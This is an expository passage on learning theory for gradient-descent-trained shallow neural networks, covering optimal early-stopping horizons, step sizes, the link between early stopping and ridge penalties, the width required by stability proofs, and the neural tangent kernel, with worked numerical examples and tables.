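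Data can support the complexity assumption only in part, since W* and L(W*) are unknown and α describes a limit. The comparator's penalised population risk is at most that of any other network, including the trained one, so it is at most L(W_T) + ‖W_T − W_0‖²/(2ηT), where L(W_T) can be estimated from held-out examples. If the held-out risk is 0.060 at a horizon of ηT = 10,000 and the weights have moved a distance of 10 from W_0, this bound is 0.065. If repeated measurements at identical inputs put the noise floor at 0.045, the approximation error at this horizon is at most 0.020. Without an estimate of the noise floor, the only safe benchmark is zero, and the bound on the approximation error is 0.065.

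Data can also be evidence against the assumption. If the labels have no noise and Q keeps growing in proportion to n, the regression function has no finite kernel norm. But label noise also makes Q grow in proportion to n, so we cannot tell from Q alone whether the function is simple with noisy labels or complicated with noiseless ones.

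## When should training stop, and with what step size?

Longer training shrinks the approximation error but raises the bound on the generalization error, so the sum of the bounds is smallest at some intermediate training time. That time depends on the number of examples, the risk of the best network and the complexity assumption.

### Adding up the bounds

Suppose the horizon ηT is at most n and the network is wide enough for the earlier results to hold (the next section covers how wide). Let A be the approximation error at penalty 1/(ηT).

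The stability bound limits the generalization error to a constant times ηT/n times the average training loss. The comparator's penalised risk is L(W*) + A, and the average training loss of the run is at most a constant times this. The optimization error is at most of the same order as the other two errors. The excess risk is therefore at most a constant times

(ηT/n) · (L(W*) + A) + A

Since ηT is at most n, the product (ηT/n) · A is no larger than A, which leaves

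E[L(W_T)] − L(W*) ≲ (ηT/n) · L(W*) + A

Lei and colleagues prove this bound for a width of order (ηT)³.

### The best horizon

Under the regularity assumption, A is at most c_α (ηT)^(−α). If K is the constant in front of the first term, the bound becomes

K · L(W*) · ηT/n + c_α (ηT)^(−α)

Setting the derivative with respect to ηT to zero gives the best horizon:

ηT = (α c_α n / (K · L(W*)))^(1/(1+α))

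At this horizon the first term is α times the second, and both are of order n^(−α/(1+α)). When α = 1, meaning the best network is at a fixed distance from the start, the horizon grows like √n and the excess risk falls like 1/√n. Noisier problems call for shorter training, since L(W*) is in the denominator of the horizon.

In the low-noise case, L(W*) = 0, so the first term vanishes and leaves A and the product (ηT/n) · A, which was small enough to drop before. Longer training now lowers the bound until the horizon ηT reaches order n. After that, the stability bound grows like the square of ηT/n and outweighs the fall in A. A horizon of order n therefore gives a rate of n^(−α), or 1/n for α = 1.

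| Regularity exponent α | Best horizon, L(W*) > 0 | Rate, L(W*) > 0 | Best horizon, L(W*) = 0 | Rate, L(W*) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(1/2) | n^(−1/2) | n | n^(−1) |
| 1/2 | n^(2/3) | n^(−1/3) | n | n^(−1/2) |
| 1/4 | n^(4/5) | n^(−1/5) | n | n^(−1/4) |

Real problems rarely have L(W*) exactly equal to zero, but the bound changes gradually between the two cases. If W* lies at distance D from the start, then A is at most D²/(2ηT). Keeping the product term and minimising over the horizon gives

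√(2K · L(W*) · D²/n) + K · D²/(2n)

The second part dominates as long as L(W*) is at most of order D²/n. If L(W*) is small but nonzero, the bound therefore falls like 1/n at first, then like 1/√n once the sample is large enough for the remaining noise to matter.

### A worked example

Take n = 10,000 examples, a best network with L(W*) = 0.1 and a squared distance ‖W* − W_0‖² = 4. The approximation error is then at most 2/(ηT), and the bound is

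K · ηT/100,000 + 2/(ηT)

The constant K matters a good deal. The table uses K = 1, which is correct for linear regression under conditions given below, and K = 4e ≈ 10.9, which comes from the stability bound for networks with smoothness constant ρ = 1. For each K, the table lists the best horizon, a tenth of that horizon and ten times that horizon.

| K | Horizon ηT | Generalization term | Approximation term | Sum |
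|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0.0004 | 0.0447 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 447 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 4,472 | 0.0447 | 0.0004 | 0.045 |
| 4e | 14 | 0.0015 | 0.1475 | 0.149 |
| 4e | 136 | 0.0147 | 0.0147 | 0.029 |
| 4e | 1,356 | 0.1475 | 0.0015 | 0.149 |

A horizon ten times too long or too short makes the bound five times its minimum, while an error of a factor of two adds only 25 per cent. Someone who knows neither K nor the distance could set the horizon to √n = 100. With K = 4e, the bound would then be 0.031, which is close to the minimum.

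The simple formula omits part of the stability bound and the approximation error in the average training loss. Including them raises the minimum from 0.029 to 0.032. The bound becomes about 0.15 at a tenth of the best horizon and 0.21 at ten times that horizon, so overshooting raises it more than undershooting by the same factor. The proof by Lei and colleagues also multiplies the average training loss by a factor of up to 2, which approaches 1 as the network gets wider.

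Stopping too early can increase the true excess risk more than training too long, contrary to what the bound suggests. In the one-weight example, the excess risk is 0.143 at the best stopping point of 12 steps, 0.407 after one step, and 0.200 after 120 steps. The bound differs from the true risk because it keeps growing where the generalization error levels off. A later section covers networks trained far past the best stopping point.

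### The step size

The step size η and the number of steps T enter these bounds only through their product, provided that η is at most 1/(2ρ). For example, the generalization bound contains η²T/n² times a sum of T training losses, and this term equals (ηT)²/n² times the average of those losses. Elsewhere, η appears only in the width condition, as a factor 1 + ηρ that lies between 1 and 1.5.

Gradient descent with small steps approximately follows the gradient flow, a smooth path on which the weights move continuously downhill. The step size only sets how finely the algorithm divides the time spent on this path.

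With ρ = 1, a horizon of 136 takes 271 steps of size 0.5 or 13,560 steps of size 0.01. Both have the same guarantee, but the small steps need fifty times as much computation, so the best choice under the theory is the largest step size it allows. Practitioners often use steps larger than this limit, as a later section discusses.

### Stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent needs a different choice of step size. For T steps, with T at most of order n, Lei and colleagues prove that the excess risk, averaged over the steps, is at most of order

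A + η · L(W*)

The second term comes from the random choice of examples and does not contain T. After one pass over the data, T = n, so η equals ηT/n and the bound is the same as for full gradient descent.

The best horizon is therefore the same, but the algorithm reaches it in n small steps, so the step size has to shrink like n^(−α/(1+α)), or 1/√n for α = 1. In the worked example, reaching a horizon of 136 in one pass requires a step size of 0.0136. With fewer steps than examples, the rate would depend on T instead of n, as one would expect when the run leaves data unused. In the low-noise case, the term η · L(W*) vanishes and the step size can stay constant.

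| | Full gradient descent | Stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Step size, L(W*) > 0 | constant | n^(−α/(1+α)) |
| Steps | n^(1/(1+α)) | n |
| Example gradients | n^((2+α)/(1+α)) | n |
| Example gradients for α = 1 | n^(3/2) | n |
| Example gradients, L(W*) = 0 | n² | n |
| Rate, L(W*) > 0 | n^(−α/(1+α)) | n^(−α/(1+α)) |
| Network covered by the bound | the last one | the average over all steps |

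For the 10,000 examples above, 271 full steps of size 0.5 require 2.7 million example gradients, while one stochastic pass requires 10,000. The stochastic pass may have a smaller advantage in elapsed time, or even be slower, because a computer can calculate the 10,000 gradients of a full step in parallel but must take the stochastic steps one after another.

The last row of the table shows a real difference. A stochastic step can raise the training loss, so the theorem bounds only the average excess risk over the run, which is the expected excess risk of the network at a step chosen uniformly at random. The theorem does not bound the excess risk of the final network, which people normally use, or of a network built by averaging the weights. The average also includes the untrained network and the poor ones right after it. If the excess risk were 0.4 during the first 1 per cent of the steps,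 those steps alone would add 0.004 to the average.

### Early stopping and ridge penalties

Ridge regression adds a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the squared loss of a linear model with weights θ. The idea that a short run of gradient descent acts like this penalty is much older than the results for neural networks. In *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007) derived a stopping rule for kernel methods by balancing bias against variance, using step sizes that shrink over time. In an earlier version of the paper, Yao and colleagues reported better rates than penalised least squares in cases where that method fails, and the optimal rate of 1/√n in some cases.

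In linear models, early stopping has a similar but not identical effect to ridge regression. In a direction where the training loss has curvature s, gradient descent started from zero covers a fraction 1 − e^(−u) of the way to the least-squares solution after T small steps of size η, where u = s · ηT. Ridge regression with λ = 1/(ηT) covers a fraction u/(1 + u).

| u = s · ηT | Gradient descent | Ridge regression |
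|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.909 |

Both methods nearly ignore directions with little curvature, where the data carry little information and noise dominates. In strongly curved directions, gradient descent fits almost all of the target, while ridge regression still leaves 9 per cent unfitted at u = 10. This remaining bias can limit ridge regression's accuracy when the target is very smooth.

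The two formulas also bound the risk of gradient descent relative to that of ridge regression with λ = 1/(ηT). Gradient descent never leaves a larger part uncovered than ridge regression does, so its bias is no larger. The part it covers is at most 1.30 times as large, so its variance is at most 1.30² ≈ 1.69 times as large. Its risk is therefore at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, a result that Paik and colleagues attribute to Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019).

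Outside least squares no such formulas exist, but the basic inequality that Paik and colleagues published in December 2025 covers every smooth convex loss f. It contains the negative term −‖θ_T − z‖²/(2ηT), where z is any comparison point. The distance from θ_0 to θ_T is at most the distance from θ_0 to z plus the distance from z to θ_T, which turns the inequality into

f(θ_T) + ‖θ_T − θ_0‖²/(4ηT) ≤ min_z { f(z) + ‖z − θ_0‖²/(ηT) }

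The left side is the penalised loss at strength 1/(2ηT), in the convention with the factor ½, so it is at least the minimum at that strength. It is also at most the minimum at strength 2/(ηT). Gradient descent therefore behaves like a ridge penalty of strength 1/(ηT), within a factor of two. In the one-weight example with a sample average of 1 and a horizon of 1, the left side is 0.1668 and the two minima are 0.1667 and 0.3333, leaving out the part of the loss that does not depend on the weight. Gradient descent almost attains the lower minimum.

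Paik and colleagues saw the same pattern in experiments with linear, logistic and Poisson regression, both with more examples than weights (200 examples, 20 weights) and with fewer (100 examples, 200 weights). The penalised loss of gradient descent stayed close to the lower limit. The lowest prediction risk along the path was about the same for gradient descent and ridge regression, and neither method was consistently better.

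The basic inequality also gives a risk bound for linear regression in which K is exactly 1. Suppose that the labels are a linear function of the inputs plus independent noise with variance σ², and measure the risk on new labels at the same inputs. The excess risk of θ_T over the true weights θ* exceeds the difference in training loss by an amount that is linear in the noise and in θ_T − θ*. The negative term in the basic inequality is quadratic in θ_T − θ*, so it limits this amount, whatever θ_T is. If no input is longer than 1, averaging over the noise gives

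E[excess risk] ≤ (ηT/n) · σ²/2 + ‖θ*‖²/(2ηT)

For this model, L(W*) equals the noise floor σ²/2. The K = 1 rows in the worked example are therefore valid guarantees for linear regression with σ² = 0.2 and ‖θ*‖ = 2. The larger constant for networks comes from the stability argument.

Paik and colleagues prove versions that hold with high probability and also cover logistic and Poisson regression. With d input features on a common scale, their bound is of order ‖θ*‖σ√(d/n) up to logarithmic factors, like the one they obtain for an explicit ridge penalty. Their best stopping time depends on ‖θ*‖ and σ, which are unknown in practice. They leave stochastic gradient methods and nonconvex losses to future work.

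### Choosing the horizon without knowing α

The formula for the best horizon contains α, c_α and L(W*), which are unknown for real problems. A weak guarantee needs none of them. If the approximation error goes to zero as training gets longer, the excess risk vanishes for any horizon that grows with n but more slowly than n. Richards and Kuzborskij use this to show that early stopping is consistent with noisy labels, meaning the risk approaches the noise floor. Their horizon can be n raised to any power strictly between 0 and 1.

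The rate depends on the choice of horizon. If the horizon is n^(1/(1+β)), which would be right for an exponent β, but the true exponent is α, the generalization term is of order n^(−β/(1+β)) and the approximation term is of order n^(−α/(1+β)). The larger term determines the rate. Assuming β = 1 when α = ½ gives n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/3), and assuming β = ½ when α = 1 gives n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2).

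The usual solution is to hold out some of the data, train on the rest, measure the held-out loss at regular checkpoints and keep the weights with the lowest loss. The worked example suggests that few checkpoints are enough. With checkpoints at horizons of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 8,192, one of the 14 is within a factor of √2 of the best horizon, wherever it falls in that range. For α = 1, using that checkpoint instead of the best horizon raises the bound by at most 6 per cent.

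Holding out 2,000 of the 10,000 examples increases a bound of order 1/√n by 12 per cent, although one can retrain on all the data once the horizon is known. Comparisons between checkpoints are also noisy. If the per-example difference in loss between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean difference over 2,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.002. This is small compared with a bound of 0.03, but it can hide the difference between neighbouring checkpoints. The lowest held-out loss also tends to underestimate the population risk slightly, because the same examples were used to choose the checkpoint.

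Other rules compute the stopping time from the training data alone. The stability bound depends only on the step size, ρ, n and the training losses, so one such rule would be to stop when the training loss plus the bound on the generalization error starts to rise. This rule can stop training too early. In the one-weight example, the first step lowers the expected training loss by 0.13 but raises the bound from zero to 0.28, so the rule would allow no training, although 12 steps are best.

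Kernel methods have sharper stopping rules. *Early Stopping and Non-Parametric Regression* (Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu, 2014) gives a rule for least squares that needs no held-out data and achieves the best possible rates for several kinds of kernel, including those for functions with a given number of derivatives. The rule uses the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix and an estimate of the noise level.

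Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, do without the noise level. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs. For a linear model with weights a, it leads to a bound on the expected absolute error of a prediction:

average absolute training error + 2C‖a‖/√n + a term that does not depend on training time

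Here C bounds the typical length of an input. As the weights move away from zero, the training error falls and the norm ‖a‖ grows. The rule stops training when the sum first stops falling. The paper uses absolute errors because the version for squared errors multiplies the norm term by the largest possible error, which is usually unknown. Since gradient flow on a linear model has an exact formula, one can compute the stopping time from the eigenvalues of the data matrix without training.

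Hoang and colleagues tested the rule on MNIST images of handwritten digits. They trained a network with four hidden layers of ten units, froze the hidden layers and retrained the output weights from zero on 10,000 images. For telling 3s from 5s, the rule gave 342 steps, the bound was lowest at 357, and the loss on 1,900 test images was lowest at 356. For telling 0s from 1s, the rule gave 415 steps and the best test result came at 418.

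The rule works here because there is a wide gap between the eigenvalues. In the task with 3s and 5s, two of them are above 11,000 and the third is 48. After 356 steps, gradient descent has covered more than 98 per cent of the distance in the two strong directions and less than 2 per cent in the third, so it stops after fitting most of the signal and before fitting much of the noise.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test loss hardly depends on the stopping time. The loss is 0.1166 at the best step, 0.1167 at the 400 steps given by a rough approximation of the rule, and 0.1172 after unlimited training. The bound is minimized at the right stopping time, but its minimum of 0.2138 is almost twice the test loss.

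The rule also needs more examples than weights. With 256 weights and heavy-tailed data, it gave 45 steps for 16,384 examples, where 46 was best, but zero steps for 512 examples. With more weights than examples, it stops training at or near the start, so it cannot set the number of steps for training all the weights of an over-parameterised network. For such networks, held-out data remain the practical way to decide when to stop.

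## How wide must the network be?

The excess risk bounds hold only for networks that are wide enough. The required width is of order (ηT)^5 in the 2021 proof by Richards and Kuzborskij and (ηT)^3 in the 2022 proof by Lei and colleagues. The best ηT grows with the number of examples, so the required width does too.

### Width as a power of the sample size

Under the regularity assumption with exponent α, the best horizon is of order n^(1/(1+α)) when L(W*) > 0. Substituting this into the two conditions gives widths of order n^(5/(1+α)) and n^(3/(1+α)). The last column of the table sets all constants to 1.

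| Case | Best horizon | Width, 2021 proof | Width, 2022 proof | Units for n = 10,000, 2022 proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | n^(1/2) | n^(5/2) | n^(3/2) | 10^6 |
| α = 1/2 | n^(2/3) | n^(10/3) | n^2 | 10^8 |
| α = 1/4 | n^(4/5) | n^4 | n^(12/5) | 4·10^9 |
| L(W*) = 0 | n | n^5 | n^3 | 10^12 |

The low-noise case needs the widest network because its fast rate depends on long training. If the slower rate is acceptable, training can stop at a horizon of √n, and n^(3/2) units are enough in this case too.

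For α = 1 and L(W*) > 0, halving the excess risk bound requires four times as many examples. The cubic condition then requires eight times as many hidden units, and the older condition 32 times as many. Full gradient descent computes about n^(3/2) example gradients, and the computation for each grows in proportion to the width. Total computation under the cubic condition therefore grows like n^3, so halving the bound requires 64 times as much.

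In the earlier worked example with 10,000 examples, the best horizon was 447 for K = 1. The cubic condition requires 447³ ≈ 9·10^7 hidden units. With 20 inputs, that is 1.8 billion trained weights, or about 180,000 per example. For K = 4e, the best horizon was 136, which requires 2.5 million units. It is worth stopping a little early, because the required width grows with the cube of the horizon. Halving the horizon cuts the required width by a factor of eight and raises the simple risk bound by 25 per cent.

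Lei and colleagues also state their conditions with explicit constants. For tanh units, inputs of length at most 1, a starting loss of at most 0.5 and a comparator within distance 2 of the start, these constants raise the required width at a horizon of 100 from one million units to about eight million. At a horizon of 447, they raise it from 89 million to about 2.5 billion.

### The trade-off for other scalings

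These counts are for kernel scaling, c = ½. Wang and colleagues let c vary between ½ and 1. Their Theorem 4 bounds the excess risk by a constant times

(ηT · m^(1−2c)/n) · L(W*) + A

where A is again the approximation error at penalty 1/(ηT). The theorem requires ηT · m^(1−2c) to be at most of order n and the width to be at least of order (ηT)^(3/(2c)). The factor m^(1−2c) comes from the smoothness constant ρ. At c = ½ it equals 1, which gives the bound of Lei and colleagues.

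To get a rate from this, Wang and colleagues use the norm bound ‖W*‖ ≤ m^(½−μ) and treat the norm of the starting weights as a constant. A is then at most of order m^(1−2μ)/(ηT) for μ up to ½. They set the width to its smallest allowed order, m ≍ (ηT)^(3/(2c)), which turns both terms into powers of the horizon:

- generalization: ηT · m^(1−2c)/n = (ηT)^((3−4c)/(2c))/n
- approximation: m^(1−2μ)/(ηT) = (ηT)^(−(6μ+2c−3)/(2c))

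The approximation term falls with the horizon only if 6μ + 2c > 3, which is the same as c/3 + μ > ½. It is then at most of order 1/√n if

ηT ≳ n^(c/(6μ+2c−3)).

For c below ¾, the generalization term rises with the horizon, and it stays within 1/√n only if

ηT ≲ n^(c/(3−4c)).

Some horizon satisfies both limits if and only if 6μ + 2c − 3 ≥ 3 − 4c, which simplifies to c + μ ≥ 1. These are the conditions of Corollary 5, which gives an excess risk of O(1/√n).

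At c = μ = ½, the lower and upper limits on the horizon are both √n, so the width is n^(3/2), as in the work of Lei and colleagues. The range of possible horizons is wider when the best network is simpler. At c = ½ and μ = ¾, for example, the horizon can be anywhere from n^(1/5) to n^(1/2). With 10,000 examples and constants set to 1, that range is about 6 to 100, and the smallest width is about 250 units.

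For c of at least ¾, the horizon has no upper limit because the generalization term no longer grows. This result assumes that the network widens as the horizon grows, which makes the loss flatter, so it does not mean that a given network can be trained forever.

If the horizon and the width are chosen separately, Theorem 4 gives a rate of 1/√n at every width above the minimum. The horizon must then lie between √n · m^(1−2μ) and the smaller of √n · m^(2c−1) and m^(2c/3). For c below ¾, the upper limit on the horizon also seems to limit the width, but only because the corollary ties the two together.

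In the low-noise case the generalization term vanishes, and Corollary 5 gives a rate of O(1/n) for horizons ηT of at least n^(2c/(6μ+2c−3)). The smallest width is then n^(3/(6μ+2c−3)), the square of the width needed for the 1/√n rate. Corollary 5 states no upper limit on the horizon in this case, but Theorem 4 still requires ηT · m^(1−2c) ≲ n, so c + μ ≥ 1 is again required when c is below ¾.

### A map of the guarantees

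Substituting the shortest allowed horizon into the width gives the smallest width for the 1/√n rate:

m ≍ n^(3/(2(6μ+2c−3)))

Wang and colleagues call a network with m hidden units, trained on n examples, over-parameterised if m ≳ n and under-parameterised if m ≲ n. Because they count hidden units rather than weights, a network with 5,000 units trained on 10,000 examples is under-parameterised in this sense even if it has 100,000 weights.

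Their map has c on the horizontal axis and μ on the vertical axis. The lower boundary of the region with a guarantee follows the line μ = 1 − c from c = ½ to c = ¾, then the flatter line μ = ½ − c/3 up to c = 1. Higher up, the line μ = ¾ − c/3 marks where the smallest width equals n. Above that line, fewer hidden units than examples are enough, while between it and the lower boundary the proof needs more.

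| Scaling exponent c | 1/√n rate for μ from | Fewer units than examples suffice for μ from |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 5/8 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 3/4 | just above 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | just above 0.17 | 0.42 |

Below the lower boundary, the corollary gives no 1/√n rate, and for μ below 1/6 it gives none at any c. Wang and colleagues suspect this gap comes from their proof technique. They note that slower rates need milder conditions. For example, at c = ½ and μ = 0.4, a horizon of n^(5/7) and a width of n^(15/7) make both terms of order n^(−2/7).

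The preprint dates from 2023. The journal version, *Generalization Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), renumbers Theorem 4 and Corollary 5 as Theorem 3 and Corollary 4 but keeps their conditions and rates. Wang and colleagues now call the different treatment of c below and above ¾ an artifact of the proof. They add that a larger c improves the risk bound only if one ignores its effect on the comparator and on L(W*).

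### "Necessary" means needed by the proof

In both versions, Wang and colleagues write that over-parameterisation is "necessary" in the band between the two lines. Their theorems are upper bounds on the excess risk, so they show which widths are sufficient. To prove that a width is necessary, they would need a problem that satisfies the norm bound and on which gradient descent with a narrower network misses the 1/√n rate, and they give none. The same applies to their conclusion that over-parameterisation helps gradient descent generalize. The guarantee covers more pairs of c and μ when the network is wide, but narrower networks may do just as well where the guarantee doesn't cover them.

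Caution is also warranted because a sharper proof alone lowered the sufficient width for the same networks from n^(5/2) to n^(3/2) between 2021 and 2022. Lei and colleagues also left open whether the width has to depend on the number of steps at all. For classification data that a network can separate with a margin, a width that grows only like a power of log n is now known to suffice. *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returns to the question of minimal width for ReLU units and shows that the weights stay inside a ball around either the starting point or a reference network.

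### Does larger scaling need less width?

Wang and colleagues conclude in the abstracts of both versions that a larger scaling exponent reduces the over-parameterisation that gradient descent needs. The formula for the smallest width is consistent with this for fixed μ. At μ = ½, the smallest width is n^(3/2) for c = ½, n for c = ¾ and n^(3/4) for c = 1.

But raising c at a fixed μ also changes what the best network can compute. Let f_0 be the network with all its weights at zero, which gives the same output for every input. Since the output changes by at most B′C_x m^(½−c) per unit of distance, the norm bound implies

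|f_{W*}(x) − f_0(x)| ≤ B′C_x · m^(1−c−μ)

If c + μ exceeds 1, the right-hand side goes to zero as the network widens, and the best network becomes a constant. For c = 1, μ = ½ and 10,000 examples, with constants set to 1, the network needs at least 1,000 units. At that width, with tanh units and inputs of length at most 1, the best network's output is within 0.032 of zero for every input. If the labels are +1 and −1, its risk is at least 0.468, compared with 0.5 for always predicting zero.

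The problem is worse for a fixed data distribution. A wide tanh network can reproduce a narrower one by copying its units, as in the earlier teacher example. So if some network predicts better than a constant, the best network at larger widths does too, and its output cannot approach a constant as the width grows. A norm bound with c + μ > 1 can therefore hold at all widths only if no network predicts better than a constant.

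Wang and colleagues point out this restriction for c above ¾, where the condition c/3 + μ > ½ forces c + μ above 1. They also stress that Theorem 4 itself does not use the norm bound. The restriction also applies to smaller c, where Corollary 5 requires c + μ ≥ 1. The output can then avoid approaching a constant only when c + μ = 1.

On the line μ = 1 − c, 6μ + 2c − 3 equals 3 − 4c. The lower and upper limits on the horizon coincide, and the smallest width is n^(3/(2(3−4c))). Wang and colleagues do not state this formula, but it follows from their conditions.

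| Scaling exponent c | Horizon | Smallest width | Units for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | n^0.5 | n^1.5 | 10^6 |
| 0.6 | n | n^2.5 | 10^10 |
| 0.65 | n^1.625 | n^3.75 | 10^15 |
| 0.7 | n^3.5 | n^7.5 | 10^30 |

So when the output does not vanish, a larger scaling exponent needs more width, and the requirement grows without limit as c approaches ¾.

The linear regression function v · x with ‖v‖ = 1 shows why. A tanh network can represent it almost exactly by giving unit k the small weight vector a_k v · m^(c−1), which makes the squared norm of all the weights m^(2c−1). No network that represents this target has a squared norm of smaller order, because the output changes by at most m^(½−c) per unit of distance the weights move. The target therefore lies on the line c + μ = 1. At c = ½ the squared norm is 1 at every width. At c = 0.6 it is 100 for a network with 10^10 units, so training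 has to run 100 times as long to reach it, which in turn requires more width.

With a random start and a nonlinear target in the space of the neural tangent kernel, the squared distance from the starting weights to a good network also grows like m^(2c−1). Using this distance in Theorem 4 instead of the norm bound gives the same smallest width, n^(3/(2(3−4c))). This version is more useful than the corollary because, under the norm bound, the best network approaches a linear function even on the line c + μ = 1. For a linear target, ordinary linear regression has a similar 1/√n guarantee and needs no hidden units.

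### Scaling and the size of the weights

Richards and Rabbat (2021) studied how scaling and weight size interact. They show that the most negative curvature is of order d/m^c, where d is the number of inputs, m is the width and c is the scaling exponent. A width of order (d · ηT)^(1/c) therefore keeps gradient descent stable. With 20 inputs, ηT = 100 and constants set to 1, that is four million units at c = ½ and 2,000 at c = 1. As in the work of Wang and colleagues, a larger c reduces the required width but can limit what the network can express.

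Richards and Rabbat answer this with the total weight, the measure introduced earlier. Under the norm bound, the total weight is at most of order m^(1−c−μ), so it vanishes as m grows when μ exceeds 1 − c. The useful values of μ lie between (1 − c)/2 and 1 − c, where the lower value is the earlier limit for a zero start. For a given width, these values correspond to a range of norms for the best network.

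| Scaling exponent c | Useful range of μ | Norm of W* with 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 1 to 10 |
| 0.65 | 0.175 to 0.35 | 4 to 20 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 to 0.25 | 10 to 32 |

The range moves towards larger norms as c rises, so Richards and Rabbat predict that networks with larger scaling learn larger weights. In one passage they equate larger norms with larger μ, which is the reverse of their assumption. They expect the effect on generalization to depend on the problem.

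They tested the prediction on three classification datasets: HIGGS and SUSY, from particle physics, and COVTYPE, which records types of forest cover. They trained a two-layer sigmoid network with logistic loss, using full gradient descent from the zero hidden layer and random output weights mentioned earlier. They estimated the population risk every 500 steps and stopped once it had risen for more than five checks in a row.

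| Dataset | Step size | Training examples | Test examples | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGGS, SUSY | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 on each of 2 subsets |
| COVTYPE | 0.001 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 10 on 1 subset |

On all three datasets, the norm of the hidden-layer weights rose with c, and the test error fell as the network got wider. The experiments cover only c from 0.5 to 0.65 because the number of steps needed increased with c, which agrees with the earlier estimate that the horizon has to grow like m^(2c−1).

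The rise in the norm is weak evidence that scaling changes what a network learns. A larger c divides the output by a larger number, so the weights must grow even if the network learns the same function. For a nearly linear function, raising c from 0.5 to 0.65 multiplies the required norm by m^0.15, which is about 2.8 for m = 1,000 units. The experiments also do not test the width conditions, because a fall in test error with width does not show whether the 1/√n rate fails below some width.

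## Can faster rates be proved, and for deeper networks?

With noisy labels, the stability bounds never give a rate faster than 1/√n, however smooth the regression function is, and their proofs rely on the simple Hessian of a two-layer network. Kernel proofs give rates that approach 1/n for very smooth regression functions, and some of them cover networks of any depth. But they assume more about the regression function and apply only to networks so wide that their gradients hardly change during training.

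### The neural tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel in 2018. For two inputs x and x′, it is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output at the starting weights:

K_m(x, x′) = ∇f_{W_0}(x) · ∇f_{W_0}(x′)

A step of gradient descent changes the weights by −(η/n) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) ∇f(x_i). A small change in the weights changes the output at x by its inner product with ∇f(x). Near the start of training, one step therefore changes the output at x by about

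−(η/n) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) K_m(x_i, x)

The kernel thus measures how strongly an error on the training example x_i moves the prediction at x.

For the two-layer network with kernel scaling and a trained hidden layer,

K_m(x, x′) = (x · x′) · (1/m) Σ_k σ′(w_k · x) σ′(w_k · x′)

K_m is an average over random hidden units, so it approaches a fixed function K as the width grows. For ReLU units and two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ, the limit is cos θ · (π − θ)/(2π). It equals 0.5 for identical inputs, 0.167 at 60 degrees and 0 at a right angle. With 10,000 independent units, K_m at 60 degrees is typically within about 0.002 of 0.167. Suppose the only training example has a label 1 above the current prediction, and the step size is 0.5. One step then raises the prediction at that input by 0.25 and at an input 60 degrees away by 0.083, and leaves the prediction at a right angle unchanged.

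Kernel gradient descent does away with the weights and applies the same rule to a function g, starting from zero:

g_{t+1}(x) = g_t(x) − (η/n) Σ_i (g_t(x_i) − y_i) K(x_i, x)

This method is linear in g, so we can analyse it separately along each eigenfunction Φ_i of the kernel. Averaging K(x, x′)Φ_i(x′) over x′ from the input distribution gives λ_iΦ_i(x), where λ_i is the eigenvalue. With unlimited data and small steps, the method behaves like gradient descent on a linear model and learns a fraction 1 − e^(−ηTλ_i) of the target's component along Φ_i, so it learns the components with large eigenvalues first.

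### The source condition

Write the regression function as a weighted sum of eigenfunctions, f* = Σ_i c_i Φ_i. It is easy to learn if the coefficients with small eigenvalues are themselves small. The source condition with smoothness β > 0 makes this precise:

Σ_i (c_i/λ_i^β)² ≤ B²

A larger β gives more weight to the coefficients with small eigenvalues, so the condition becomes stricter. At β = ½ the sum is the squared kernel norm of f*, so the condition requires f* to lie in the kernel's function space with norm at most B.

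The kernel from the earlier jump example, whose squared norm is the integral of the squared slope on [0, 1], shows what values of β to expect. Its eigenfunctions are the cosine waves cos(iπx), and its eigenvalues fall like 1/i². A function that jumps at x = ½ has coefficients of order 1/i, which satisfy the condition for every β below ¼. The function |x − ½| is continuous but has a kink, so its coefficients are of order 1/i² and satisfy the condition for every β below ¾.

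For neural networks, β = ½ is a strong requirement when there are many inputs. Nguyen and Mücke report that, on the sphere, the tangent kernel of a ReLU network has the same function space as the Laplace kernel, a standard kernel in statistics. With d inputs, a function needs roughly d/2 derivatives to belong to that space, or about ten for 20 inputs.

Smoothness also depends on which layers are trained, because each layer contributes its own kernel. In *Optimal Rates for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent under Neural Tangent Kernel Regime*, Nitanda and Suzuki (2020) built regression functions on the unit circle from eigenfunctions of the output layer's kernel, the input layer's kernel, or the sum of the two. They then trained only the output layer, only the input layer, or both layers of a two-layer network. Over ten runs, learning was fast when they trained the matching layer or both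 layers, and much slower when they trained only the other layer.

### The effective dimension

The second assumption concerns the kernel and the inputs, not the labels. The effective dimension at penalty λ is

N(λ) = Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + λ)

An eigenvalue much larger than λ adds almost 1 to N(λ), and one much smaller adds almost nothing. N(1/(ηT)) is therefore roughly the number of components that training has learned by the horizon ηT. The assumption is that N(λ) is at most a constant times λ^(−γ), where the capacity γ is between 0 and 1.

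If λ_i = 1/i², then N(0.01) is about 15 and N(0.0001) is about 157. Making the penalty 100 times smaller raises the effective dimension about tenfold, so γ = ½. Linear regression with d inputs has only d nonzero eigenvalues, so N(λ) never exceeds d and γ = 0. The value γ = 1 is always allowed, because the eigenvalues of a bounded kernel have a finite sum.

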